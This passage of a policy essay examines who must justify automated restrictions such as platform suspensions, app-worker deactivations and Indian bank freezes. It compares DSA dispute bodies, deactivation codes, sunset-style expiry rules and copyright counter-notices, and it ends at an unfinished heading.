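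The EU's Digital Services Act divides the work of justification between the platform and the user. Under Article 17, the platform must give a statement of reasons by the time the restriction takes effect and disclose any use of automated means. Article 20 then gives the user six months to complain free of charge, and requires qualified staff to supervise the response. But under Article 20(4), the platform has to reverse its decision only if the complaint contains sufficient grounds to think that the content was lawful and within the platform's rules, or information indicating that the user's conduct did not warrant the measure. Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission accordingly advises users, in *Disagreement with a provider's decision*, to include a clear explanation and any supporting evidence.

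The platform has the first burden of production, but the user must then make the case for a reversal. That will be hard for someone who received a vague statement of reasons, like many in Brandes's sample. The Act sets no fixed deadline for an answer, and the restriction stays in place while the user waits or takes the dispute to an out-of-court body.

### Workers who lose access to an app

Laws on app-based work go further, since closing an account can end someone's income overnight. EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance took effect in January 2025, and the Australian Government's *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Instrument 2024* (2024) followed in February 2025. All three regulate deactivation (closing or suspending a worker's account), but what platforms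 must prove differs among them.

| Law | Who decides | What the platform must show, and to what standard | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account | Written reasons, and a precise and substantiated reply if the worker asks for a review. It sets no standard of proof for the alleged conduct | Reasons by the day the decision takes effect; reply within two weeks |
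| Seattle ordinance | The platform, after a fair investigation. Someone with authority to reinstate the worker must certify the reply to a challenge | That the worker broke a reasonable rule, on the preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) | 14 days' notice, except for egregious misconduct; normally 14 days to answer a challenge |
| Australian code | The platform, after a human has considered the worker's response | A valid reason that the platform believes, on reasonable grounds, has a factual basis | A "reasonable" time |
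| Australian tribunal, if the platform broke the code | The Fair Work Commission | That the conduct occurred, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) | The worker has 21 days to apply |

The directive leaves national law to decide who loses when a customer and a driver contradict each other and there is no other evidence. It does shift the burden of proof for retaliation. If a worker establishes facts suggesting that the platform dismissed them for using their rights under the directive, the platform must prove that it had other grounds. Under Seattle's ordinance, the platform bears the burden in ordinary disputes too, because evenly balanced evidence does not meet the ordinance's standard.

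In Australia the burden depends on whether the platform followed the procedure in the deactivation code. The platform must normally warn the worker first, then send a preliminary notice detailed enough for a reasonable person to understand the reason. A human must consider any response. But if the worker does not adequately answer a customer's complaint that would justify deactivation if true, the code treats the reason as established, and the worker loses without any finding that the complaint was true. A platform that complies with the code has not acted unfairly in law, and the tribunal does not decide for itself what happened. FairWorkMate's *the Applicant v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026) summarises a case in which a driver with four complaints against him lost because Uber had given the warnings and notices and considered his replies.

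A platform that breaks the code faces a much harder task, as the Fair Work Commission's *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025) illustrates. A passenger said that Hotak, an Uber driver, had threatened the group with a baseball bat. Hotak denied having a weapon and said the passengers had assaulted him after he told them to stop using drugs in his car. He had called the emergency number at once and reported the incident at a police station. Uber deactivated him, then restored his access about six weeks later. It called no witnesses and conceded that it could not prove the deactivation was fair. The Commission still ordered reactivation and compensation for lost pay. If Hotak had carried the burden of proof, his own account might not have been enough.

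In Khan's case the tribunal found both warnings too vague to comply with the code, so Uber Eats had to prove what he had done rather than show a reasonable belief that he had done it. The company relied on the 2025 complaint about personal questions and on one from 2024, in which a customer said Khan had offered her money for a kiss. Neither customer gave evidence. The tribunal accepted the 2024 complaint, "very much on balance", because the customer had sent two consistent messages and had no history of false complaints, and trip data showed Khan near her address for about five minutes. It rejected the 2025 complaint, which rested on a single message that Uber Eats had not followed up. The company had also restored Khan's account just after midnight on 20 July and begun to deactivate it again that afternoon, which its witness attributed to separate teams.

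Many workers who can lose their access just as suddenly fall outside these protections. The Australian rules cover only people who have worked regularly through the platform for at least six months. The code also does not apply to serious misconduct, and Uber invoked that exception in another Fair Work Commission case about alleged sexual behaviour. Business Chamber Queensland's *The human touch* (2026) describes a ruling on a transcription business which suggests that a firm may also fall outside the law if humans intervene in allocating the work.

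### Cost, appeals and dangerous users

The first objection to this view is cost. In *Mathews* the U.S. Supreme Court warned that money spent on protecting people who probably do not qualify for a benefit may come from those who do. Platforms can similarly pass the cost of investigations on to workers and customers, and they may accept fewer new workers if removing a bad one becomes expensive. But much of what these laws require costs very little. Uber Eats could have told Khan in one sentence what the customer said he had asked her. The credit rule costs a bureau nothing until someone disputes an entry, and the Digital Services Act exempts micro and small enterprises from its complaint system.

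Critics also expect a flood of appeals, and Australia's employment tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, is under strain. It received 44,075 applications of all kinds in the year to June 2025, according to HRD's *Fair Work Commission's 'workload is unsustainable' within current setup*. The Commission expects its workload to have grown by more than 70 per cent in three years, and has been processing 57 per cent of new applications within three working days, against a target of 90 per cent. Its general manager says people who represent themselves in dismissal cases often rely on AI-generated content, according to The Nightly's *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims ‘placing strain’*.

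App workers account for little of this. The Fair Work Commission appears to number deactivation cases in order, and *Tanzeel Ur Rehman v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026), filed on 30 December 2025, was number 384 for that year, which suggests that such cases make up about 1 per cent of the total caseload. Some of them were also avoidable. Uber Eats did not contest that it had treated Rehman unfairly, and reactivated him about seven weeks after he applied. A better check before the deactivation might have spared both sides the case. Social media companies would face far more appeals, because they close far more accounts and appealing takes only a few clicks. They could use something like the credit bureaus' exception for frivolous disputes, if they also had to tell the user what the appeal is missing.

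This burden is harder to reconcile with protecting customers from dangerous workers. Uber Eats argued that customers should be able to report threatening behaviour without having to give evidence. The tribunal replied that the company was free to adopt that policy, but might then be unable to prove its case. It reinstated Khan even though it found that he had probably offered a customer money for a kiss. Uber Eats had weakened its position by letting him return to work after that complaint, but this may not reassure the customers he now delivers to.

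Part of the answer is to let platforms act before they have proved anything. The Australian code lets platforms impose a suspension immediately and give notice afterwards, and withhold information about a person if disclosing it might endanger them. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act does not require a statement of reasons for deceptive high-volume commercial content, which covers much spam.

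The rest of the problem comes from the standard of proof. "More likely than not" sets the threshold at one half, which fits the decision formula only if wrongly removing a worker does as much harm as wrongly keeping one. If keeping a harasser does three times as much harm as removing an innocent worker, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent, and one detailed complaint might reach it. A law could therefore require Uber Eats to disclose the accusation, produce its evidence and persuade the tribunal, but only to that lower standard. Australian law instead requires the tribunal not to make findings of serious misconduct lightly. This protects workers from a damaging label, but it makes proof hardest for the allegations where wrongly lifting a restriction could hurt customers most.

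## The case for restrictions that end unless renewed

The complaint that closed Khan's Uber Eats account was evidence about one conversation on one night. If he had then made a thousand more deliveries without another complaint, the first complaint would have been weaker evidence about him than it was in July 2025. Most restrictions continue until someone lifts them, even when the evidence for them has weakened in this way. The third view would give every restriction an expiry date, and whoever imposed it would have to state grounds for renewing it. This would help even people who don't know they can appeal, or whose appeals nobody reads.

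### Sunset clauses

Legislatures use the same device, called a sunset clause, when they grant a power they may later regret. The clause ends the law on a set date unless the legislature votes to extend it. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) argues that such a clause replaces a "presumption of continuance" with one of discontinuance. Legislators tend to put off difficult votes, which keeps a power in place under a permanent law but ends it under a sunset clause.

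A sunset clause also changes who needs a majority. The U.S. Congress can give the president a permanent power by simple majority, but the president will usually veto a bill that takes it away, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. With a sunset clause, a simple majority can end the power by declining to renew it. To win renewal, the executive has to explain how it has used the power and why it still needs it, which matters most for secret programmes that Congress otherwise struggles to examine.

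Much of this applies to automated restrictions. Their imposers also neglect old cases, and restricted parties know little about what the imposer has found. But a president who wants a power renewed has to persuade Congress. If an imposer such as a platform can renew its own restriction without anyone else's approval, expiry puts a much lighter burden on it.

### How the evidence fades

Suppose a bank flags 100 accounts as belonging to money mules, people who let fraudsters pass stolen money through their accounts, and 60 of the flags are right. The bank limits the size of payments but lets all 100 customers keep using their accounts. Each day, a mule's account has about a 5 per cent chance of showing a further sign of fraud, such as a new complaint from a victim. The probability that it shows none for t days is q(t) = exp(−0.05t), which is 0.22 at day 30, so about 13 of the 60 mules' accounts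 still look clean by then. If innocent customers never show such a sign, all 40 of their accounts also look clean. The probability that a clean-looking account belongs to a mule is then 13/(13 + 40), or about 25 per cent, down from 60 per cent when the accounts were flagged.

More generally, let p0 be the probability on the day of the flag that the restriction is warranted. After t days without a further sign, Bayes' rule gives

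p(t) = p0 q(t) / (p0 q(t) + 1 − p0).

The numerator is the share of flagged parties who are guilty but have shown nothing more, and the denominator adds the innocent ones. In the bank's case, p(t) falls below 0.1 near day 52. Since a restriction is only worth keeping while p exceeds H/(H + L), the formula also gives the day on which it should end:

t = (1/0.05) × ln(p0/(1 − p0) × L/H).

If a wrong release does nine times as much harm as a wrong restriction, the restriction should expire after 52 days. If it does three times as much, the period is 30 days, and if the harms are equal, it is 8. With flags that are right 90 per cent of the time, the nine-to-one period is 88 days. Any single expiry period will therefore be too long for some restrictions and too short for others. The result also depends on how often innocent customers set off the system again. If they have a 1 per cent chance of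 doing so each day, the 52 days become 65.

All of this assumes that the restricted party can still misbehave. A total lock prevents that, so mules and innocent customers have equally clean records, q(t) stays at 1, and p stays at 0.6 for as long as the lock lasts. An imposer that waits for evidence of good conduct before lifting a total lock will therefore never get it. Once Uber Eats had closed Khan's account, for example, no customer could complain about him, so a year without complaints would not have been evidence of good conduct.

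This is a good argument for partial restrictions and for probation, in which the restricted party regains access under closer monitoring. A bank can lock the disputed sum and monitor the rest of the account, and a platform can let a suspended user post to a small audience. However, guilty parties can do some harm in the meantime, and under tighter limits evidence emerges more slowly. If the bank's payment limits halve the rate at which mules reveal themselves, the wait grows from 52 days to 104.

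Investigation can also produce evidence during a total lock. Here q(t) is the probability that an investigation of a guilty party has found nothing by day t, and p falls as the investigation continues without findings. But if nobody has investigated, the lack of findings is no evidence of innocence, and the case for expiry has to depend on the harm the restriction does. Each further week without its working capital may harm a small business more than the week before, so H can rise while p stays the same. With p at 0.6, the restriction stops being worthwhile once H is more than one and a half times L. Expiry also gives the imposer a reason to investigate before the deadline.

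### Time limits in use

Many existing rules limit how long a restriction can last. Rule 2165 of FINRA, which regulates American brokers, lets a firm hold a suspicious withdrawal or trade by a customer who is 65 or older or has an impairment that makes them vulnerable. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment if they suspect a fraudster is deceiving the customer. Under Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, police can order banks to restrict such a customer's transfers. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only for a "reasonable period". RFC 6471, a technical guide from 2012, advises on blocklists, which mail servers consult to reject messages from computers known to send spam.

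| Restriction | Trigger | Length | Ground for continuing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2165 hold | Reasonable belief that someone is financially exploiting the customer | 15 business days | 10 more if the firm's internal review supports the belief, then 30 more if it has also reported the case to a state agency or a court | The firm, though an agency or court can end or extend the hold |
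| UK payment delay | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer | Up to four business days after the bank receives the order | None; the bank must then pay or refuse | The bank |
| Singapore restriction order | Reasonable belief that the customer will send money to a scammer | Up to 30 days | The customer still needs protection; at most five extensions | The police |
| DSA Article 23 suspension | Frequent manifestly illegal content, after a warning | A "reasonable period" | The Article sets none | The platform |
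| Email blocklist entry under RFC 6471 | Spam, or another condition that the list tracks | Depends on the type of listing; very short for fast automated lists | The reason for the listing still exists | The list's operator, often through software |

FINRA's rule requires more of the firm at each extension. A broker can start a hold on its own belief, but must review the case to extend the hold to 25 business days and tell an outside body about it to reach 55. The British rule is the strictest about time, since a bank that is still unsure after four days cannot keep waiting. Singapore's orders can last about 180 days with all extensions, which would be harsh if they cut people off from all their money, but customers can ask the police for access to pay bills and living expenses. *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It* (Gupta, 2026) points out that Singapore's law tries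 to protect people who are being deceived. The time limit gives the police and the family time to convince the victim, and has little to do with fading suspicion of the account holder.

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act sets the weakest time limit. Platforms must state in their terms how long suspensions last, but they choose the length themselves. The Act also allows them to take stricter measures against serious crimes, and it did not end permanent bans in Europe.

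Email blocklists are the restrictions best suited to expiry. RFC 6471 advises that listings should generally be temporary, because a spam problem often ends, or the address passes to a new owner, long before anyone removes the entry. Lists that detect spam quickly can use very short expiry periods, since a computer that starts sending spam again will soon be relisted. A blocked computer can still send messages, even though mail servers reject them, so the list's operator keeps receiving evidence. In the decay formula, q(t) falls quickly even while the restriction is in force.

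### India's frozen bank accounts

India has been adding time limits to a system that used to freeze accounts indefinitely. When a victim of online fraud reports a payment, the police enter the complaint into a national platform called CFCFRMS, which traces the money. If the money has left the first account, the trace moves to the next one, and each bank locks as much of the disputed sum as it finds.

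*Problem With CFCFRMS* (Kushwaha, 2026) describes an architecture firm in Kochi whose bank locked more than ₹1.35 million in two of its accounts without notice. The bank said only that the Mumbai police had ordered the lock after a complaint from a man in Gujarat. It gave the firm an officer's contact details, but no one answered the firm's calls or emails. The firm eventually learned that two payments had been flagged, at the ninth and tenth steps of the money trail. One was an advance from a genuine client, and the other had come from the firm's own account. A payment nine steps from a theft is much weaker evidence than one straight from the victim, but the system locked both kinds.

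Kushwaha writes that until this year, a disputed ₹10 (about ten US cents) routinely led to a freeze on an entire account holding hundreds of thousands of rupees. Fraud victims gained little from these freezes. By November 2025, banks had stopped about ₹76 billion in suspected proceeds of fraud, but only ₹1.67 billion, about 2 per cent, had gone back to them.

On 2 January 2026 the Ministry of Home Affairs issued a standard operating procedure for these cases. It tells banks to hold only the disputed sum and makes freezing the whole account an exception. Leaving the rest of the account usable also improves the evidence, because a mule may receive more stolen money, while an innocent firm will continue to trade normally.

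The procedure also sets deadlines for complaints. A customer complains to the bank, which checks the customer and the payment. If the bank is convinced the payment was genuine, it has seven days to file a grievance with the police. The investigating officer then has 15 days to lift the hold or give reasons for refusing. If the officer doesn't respond, the grievance goes automatically to a district officer, who has another 15 days.

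Under the procedure, the bank should lift a hold if no lawful direction about it arrives within 90 days of the bank filing the grievance. Citing The Indian Express, Singh (2026) reported in *New MHA SOP eases refunds for cyber fraud cases below ₹50,000* that this rule covers only sums under ₹50,000, and Kushwaha reads it the same way. But the procedure's text sets no upper limit for this rule. The ₹50,000 figure comes from a different part, on returning money to victims, which requires a registered criminal case for larger sums.

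The 90-day rule has other, more important limits. Customers get no release if they never complain or if their bank doesn't believe them. The police can ask for up to 90 more days, so a hold can last about six months after the complaint even if every deadline is met. The bank must also find that no court case or other investigation needs the money, and it must follow police instructions when it lifts the hold. A cautious bank could treat the lack of an instruction as a reason to wait, which would defeat the purpose of the deadline. The standard police notice to banks adds to the confusion because it counts the 90 days from the start of the hold and uses the word "may" for the bank's lifting of it.

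The most severe restrictions, the seizure of a whole account and the suspension of online banking, have no such deadline. Customers can appeal against them, first to a district officer and then to a state one, but the procedure never ends them automatically. India has therefore put an end date only on the least harmful restriction, and only for people who contest it.

#### Holds that banks impose themselves

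Banks also impose holds on their own suspicion, without a complaint from a victim. On 4 August 2026, India's Supreme Court gave the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), four weeks to write a procedure for accounts linked to fraud, according to Saxena's *SC Asks RBI To Frame SOP For Handling Mule Accounts* (2026). The RBI's September draft proposed holds of up to 60 days and gave customers 20 days to explain a flagged payment, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026). It covered payments of ₹1,000 or more that a bank's monitoring systems had flagged, including those that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026).

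The RBI's final rules, issued on 27 November, halved the maximum. According to Gupta, the rules give customers seven days to explain, and the bank another seven days to decide. If the bank keeps the hold, or the customer doesn't answer, the bank must report the case to the police with its reasons. The bank must lift the hold on day 31 if no valid direction to continue has arrived within 30 days and its closer check of the customer has satisfied it. The rules also require a high degree of suspicion and a senior person's approval before a hold, and warn banks against mechanically holding whole accounts.

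This rule is closer to real expiry than the January procedure, because the time limit starts with the hold and runs even if the customer says nothing. Thirty days is also the right length in the earlier mule example if a wrong release does three times as much harm as a wrong hold. But the condition about the bank's check weakens the rule considerably, because a bank that remains unsatisfied has no clear duty to release the money. The customer may still have to persuade it. Banks must follow the rules from 1 July 2027 and may adopt them earlier.

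#### The courts and the critics

Indian courts had begun to limit freezes before the January procedure. In November 2025 the Bombay High Court held that investigators can freeze the disputed amount but not the entire account (Financial Express, *HC rules against freezing of cyber fraud accounts*, 2025). The Kerala High Court (2026) says it consistently issues similar orders, except when the bank itself suspects that the customer is using the account for cybercrime.

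The Allahabad High Court ruled in February 2026 that a police notice to freeze an account is illegal if it doesn't state the amount. The court accepted that police may need to freeze an account urgently for a limited period, but Verdictum reports that even then they must send the bank a seizure order within three to four days. In August the same court heard the case of Ritesh Yadav, a supplier of construction material. After ₹36,000 from a disputed transaction reached one of his accounts, the freeze spread to his accounts at other banks. Upadhyay (2026) reports in *Allahabad High Court Directs Banks To Follow MHA SOP For Frozen Accounts* that Yadav offered to leave the ₹36,000 locked if he could use the rest, and the court ordered that arrangement. The judges said that such petitions had flooded the court, and told banks to advertise the new complaint route in branches and online.

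The Rajasthan High Court ruled on 105 petitions in August and held that a bank account freeze must not continue indefinitely merely because an investigation is pending, according to Prasad (2026), in *Rajasthan High Court Issues Guidelines To Combat Blanket Freezing Of Bank Accounts*. The investigating officer and a supervisor must periodically review whether the freeze is still necessary. The court set no interval for these reviews, and Prasad's account of the guidelines mentions no automatic release if the officers neglect them. A duty to review is weaker than automatic expiry because a missed review leaves the account frozen.

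The Supreme Court wants account holders to try the new complaint route first, without losing their right to go to court. It also asked the authorities for figures on complaints by state and by bank, according to The Pioneer's *SC gives RBI four weeks to frame SOP on cyber fraud accounts* (2026). On 30 November the court gave banks 48 hours to pay victims once an authority orders a refund, unless they record specific reasons for delay. Some banks had taken weeks or months, *Digital arrest scams* (Mohanty, 2026) reports. The deadline speeds up refunds but doesn't limit how long a freeze can last before an authority orders a refund.

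Kushwaha, an advocate who represents account holders, calls the January procedure an improvement but says compliance is uneven. The procedure has no statutory force, so banks usually obey old-style orders to freeze everything. Customers still tend to discover a freeze when a payment fails. The officer who ordered it and the magistrate who can lift it are often in another state. Kushwaha proposes written notice within 48 hours, a national desk for cases that cross state borders, and a judge's approval for any hold longer than 90 days. The existing 90-day rule is broader than he thinks, but the last proposal would still help because police can now extend a hold without asking a judge.

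### Offenders who wait

Critics of expiry object that a guilty party can behave well until the restriction ends. Suppose that, in the decay formula's example of 60 mules and 40 innocent customers, 12 of the mules know about the deadline and do nothing suspicious until it passes. By day 52, about 4 of the other 48 mules also still look clean, so the probability that a clean account belongs to a mule is 16/56, or about 28 per cent, rather than 10 per cent if none of them did this. However long the bank waits, the probability never falls below 12/52, or 23 per cent. A bank with a threshold of 25 per cent should therefore wait 72 days instead of 30, and a bank with a threshold of 10 per cent should never release anyone on good conduct alone.

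Some offenders, however, lose money by waiting. A spammer or money mule who stays quiet for 72 days loses 72 days of income, and can lose the account again soon after resuming. The imposer can also keep monitoring after the restriction ends, and impose a longer one next time on less evidence. These measures work well against conduct that is profitable only when repeated, which is why short listings suit email blocklists.

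Restrictions that end unless renewed work badly when a single large sum is at stake. If a bank holds ₹1 million of stolen money and releases it on day 31, the fraudster needs only one withdrawal. Normal activity on the account in the meantime is also weak evidence of who owns the money. It makes sense to let the restriction on the account expire but keep the disputed money locked until someone decides whose it is, with a deadline for that decision. Indian police can already give held money to a victim who signs a bond promising to return it if a court so orders. A bank could release money to an account holder on similar terms, although a bond from a fraudster with no other assets would be worth little.

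### Renewal as routine

An expiry date does little if whoever imposed the restriction always renews it. A platform could write a script that extends every suspension the night before it ends, giving the original flag as the reason. It can also be hard to let a power lapse. Congress extended Section 702, an American surveillance power with a sunset clause, in December 2023 despite widespread alarm about misuse by the FBI, and renewed it again in April 2024, in the early hours after it had expired. Lauenroth thinks the clause was still worthwhile because it forced the executive to defend the power in public. Private renewals by a bank or platform don't have this benefit.

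Several existing time limits have better safeguards. FINRA's longest extension requires a report to an outside body, Singapore limits the number of extensions, and Kushwaha's proposal would involve a judge. A rule could also require the imposer to show something new, such as a second complaint or a finding from its investigation, since the original flag already justified the first period. That requirement is fair only if new evidence can appear while the restriction is in place. Under a total lock, the imposer should be able to rely on what its investigation has found, but not merely on the case still being open.

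Even an honest renewal takes work. At ten minutes each, 10,000 renewals need about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year of one person's time. That work is partly intentional, because an imposer will let restrictions lapse in weak cases if renewing them takes time. But an overworked police force may also let them lapse in strong cases, and its delay would then harm the fraud victims. Gupta worries similarly about India's small co-operative banks, which must follow the same rules as large banks but have no round-the-clock fraud desk.

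Those who impose restrictions may also use them more often when they are temporary. Lauenroth rejects the equivalent worry about sunset clauses, arguing that critics have found only a correlation between temporary laws and legislative overreach. For automated restrictions, though, the decision formula does imply this effect. Suppose a wrong release does 3 units of harm, a wrongful permanent ban does 9, and a wrongful 30-day suspension does 1. The threshold is 9/12, or 75 per cent, for the ban, but only 1/4, or 25 per cent, for the suspension. A platform that introduces expiry can therefore justify suspending more innocent people, each for less time. It loses that justification if it then renews the suspensions without new evidence.

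## The case for a burden that moves between the parties

Under the fourth view, the imposer may restrict first, on fairly thin evidence. If the restricted party then gives a modest reason to doubt the restriction, the imposer must produce its evidence by a deadline, or the restriction ends. Someone whom a platform has wrongly suspended for 30 days therefore has a way to seek an early end to the suspension.

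This saves money because the imposer has to gather evidence only when someone objects. Suppose a platform suspends 1,000 accounts, 100 of them wrongly, and gathering the evidence costs $10 a case. Justifying every suspension would cost $10,000. If 60 of the 100 innocent users object, along with 90 of the 900 guilty ones, the platform has to justify only 150 suspensions, for $1,500. Mistakes make up 40 per cent of those cases but only 10 per cent of all suspensions, so the platform reviews the cases most likely to be mistakes. However, the 40 innocent users who never object stay suspended.

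The result depends on how hard it is to object. If one click is enough, a spammer can write a script that contests every suspension, but few innocent users will object if they need a lawyer. The objection process should therefore deter dishonest people more than honest ones, as an identity check does, for example by penalizing lies.

### The copyright counter-notice

American copyright law has worked this way since 1998. Section 512 of the Copyright Act protects platforms from liability for what their users upload, as long as they remove material when a copyright owner complains. Subsection (g) gives the user a way to get it back. A teacher could use it, for example, if a platform removed a video lecture because a film studio complained that it contained a clip from one of the studio's films.

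| Step | Who must act | Time allowed | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of infringement | Studio | No fixed deadline | The lecture stays up |
| Removal | Platform | "Expeditiously" | The lecture stays up, but the platform may be liable for the infringement |
| Telling the teacher about the removal | Platform | Promptly | The lecture stays down, and the teacher may be able to sue the platform over the removal |
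| Counter-notice | Teacher | No fixed deadline | The lecture stays down |
| Lawsuit against the teacher | Studio | Until the platform restores the lecture, 10 to 14 business days after it receives the counter-notice | The platform puts the lecture back |

If the platform receives the counter-notice on Monday 2 March 2026, it must promptly forward a copy to the studio. It must then restore the lecture between 16 and 20 March, unless the studio first reports that it has gone to court to stop the infringement. The platform never has to decide who is right. In court, the studio must prove that the teacher copied its film, and the teacher must prove fair use if he or she relies on that defence.

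A counter-notice is short, but signing one can be intimidating. The teacher must declare, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake or a misidentification. She or he must also supply a name, address and phone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The studio declares under penalty of perjury only that it has authority to act for the copyright owner. These terms discourage a pirate with a thousand uploads, but they also discourage an honest critic who posts anonymously. Meanwhile, even a baseless complaint can keep a video offline for two weeks, which may be long enough to keep a bad review of a new film from reaching its audience in time.

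Platforms have a reason to keep to the timetable, because doing so protects them from liability to the studio for restoring the lecture and to the teacher for removing it. But a platform that ignores a counter-notice loses only its protection against the teacher, whose claims its terms of service often rule out anyway. Copyright owners therefore have much more power to get material removed than users have to get it restored.

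### Europe's out-of-court dispute bodies

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies a similar idea to many more kinds of restriction. A user in the EU can take a platform's decision to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator, without first going through the platform's own complaints procedure. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that there were eleven of these bodies by September 2026, all free to users. The platform pays the dispute body's costs whoever wins and must engage with it in good faith, but the body's decision does not bind the platform.

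Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board and is now funded by the fees it charges platforms, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*. Under the centre's *Rules of Procedure*, the user identifies the decision, explains the dispute in up to 3,500 characters and confirms that the information is true. This burden is lighter than that of a counter-notice because the user does not risk a perjury charge or a lawsuit.

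The Centre then asks the platform for the material, which in an account dispute is the last post that supposedly broke the rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default, without judging whether the restriction was right.

The process can work well when the platform answers. In 2025, TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech and sent the Centre the post. The Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended restoring it and removing the strike. TikTok did both. In a Dutch case, the post TikTok sent praised someone for throwing a brick into a person's apartment, and the Centre upheld the suspension.

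Such reviews are the exception. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 counts more than 10,200 decisions, of which 7,378, or 72 per cent, were defaults.

| Subject of the dispute | Decisions after seeing the material | Share of those that went against the platform | Share of decisions made by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | Nearly all |
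| Removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% | About two-thirds |
| Content that the platform left up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About one-third |
| All disputes | Nearly 3,000 | 59% | 72% |

The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible account disputes and saw the material in fewer than 3 per cent of them. More than 4,600 of the disputes involved Meta, which sent the content in fewer than 100. The gap between 35 and 59 per cent partly reflects the many complaints about posts that platforms had left up, since the rate for removed content was 52 per cent. These rates also do not measure how often platforms make mistakes, because users choose which decisions to contest and platforms largely determine which ones the Centre can review.

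The Centre also turns away disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation and child sexual abuse material, so it could not have helped many of the people who wrote to the Oversight Board about their bans.

### Winning without getting the account back

Even when a user wins by default, the account stays closed unless the platform chooses to reopen it. Frustrated users write to the Centre about this every week. The Centre doesn't know how many of its decisions platforms carry out, because platforms don't report this consistently. Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 disputes over posts that platforms had left up, and the Centre knew of only a handful in which the platform had followed its decision.

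User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has better figures for 2025. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work at User Rights, reports on its decisions about restricted content where it expected the platform to supply that content. In 66 per cent of these decisions, User Rights lacked the information for a full review, and it found for the user in nearly all of those. Across all its cases, the outcome matched its recommendation almost 90 per cent of the time at TikTok but about 13 per cent at Meta. These rates include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform or the platform corrected itself early. Users got what they asked for in 69 per cent of cases at TikTok, 53 per cent at LinkedIn and under 7 per cent at Meta.

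The mix of cases may explain some of this gap, but all three companies were subject to the same law and dispute body. A default outcome binds an imposer only if someone can enforce it. An American credit bureau must delete an entry it cannot verify, and a consumer can sue if it doesn't. A European user with a default decision must persuade the platform, go to court or hope that a regulator steps in.

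The lack of enforcement also makes the platform's silence less informative. Hay and Spier's argument about missing evidence depends on the assumption that a party who could win by producing evidence will do so. But a platform pays a fee and can keep the account closed whether or not it responds to the Centre, so it has little reason to send even a post that would clearly justify the ban. A default decision is therefore almost no evidence that the ban was wrong. If the 35 per cent rate applied to the roughly 5,000 account disputes that ended in default, about 3,250 of those bans would have been justified.

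Regulators could put pressure on platforms, because failing to engage in good faith may breach the Digital Services Act. So far they have mostly studied the problem. Thomas Hughes, who runs the Appeals Centre, has stopped short of calling the platforms systematically non-compliant, Courthouse News reports. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study published in November 2026, concluded that the system works but depends on clearer law and better cooperation, though it did not assess whether the largest platforms comply. On 4 December the Commission asked the public for evidence on how the Act and its dispute bodies are working, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

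### Why platforms send nothing

Platforms often reply that a dispute falls outside Article 21. The article covers decisions about information that users provide, and platforms say they closed many of the accounts because of behaviour instead. The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper by the dispute bodies, accepts this argument for some behaviour, such as spreading malware, logging in from blocked devices or running several accounts to inflate engagement. The article might therefore not cover a suspension like that of Noah Dunnagan, whose account Google took for a bot's.

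But the dispute bodies say that platforms stretch "behaviour" to cover people they banned for a series of posts, or for impersonating someone through a profile name and picture. Thousands of cases have failed on this ground. The platforms' replies are often templates that identify neither the post nor the exact rule. One cites "account integrity and authenticity policies", although Meta has no single policy by that name. When a platform relies on this exception, the ODS Network wants it to prove, with evidence specific to the case, that no content led to the ban. This seems right, since only the platform knows what triggered its decision.

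Platforms also withhold material for privacy reasons. They doubt whether data protection law lets them share related material, such as the thread around a disputed comment, which may contain other people's personal data. *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* quotes a YouTube spokesperson as saying that the Appeals Centre lacked the privacy safeguards YouTube needed before it could share user data. The dispute bodies answer that the duty to cooperate in good faith provides a legal basis for sharing what a case requires, and that they will explain why they need any further personal data. YouTube later signed a data-sharing agreement and sent its first material, so its concern could be resolved. Privacy is also a weak reason for withholding a user's own post when that user has asked for the review.

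Platforms sometimes say they cannot find the post. This can be true, because a suspended user may be unable to open the account to look up the details. Eder and colleagues also note that some platforms struggle to track their own decisions from start to finish. The dispute bodies want platforms to give every decision a reference number. Some platforms also argue that data protection law requires them to delete account data after six months. The ODS Network points out that strikes often count against a user for longer than that, so the platforms must keep some record of them.

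Platforms also refuse disputes over restrictions that have already ended. In one example, a user posted about an election candidate on 25 November. The platform removed the post the next day and restored it on 3 December, two days after the vote, then told the dispute body that there was nothing left to dispute. If regulators accepted this argument, a platform could avoid outside review by making its restrictions short. Expiry would protect users from permanent mistakes, but they could not challenge a strike that counts towards a later ban.

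### Would binding decisions invite abuse?

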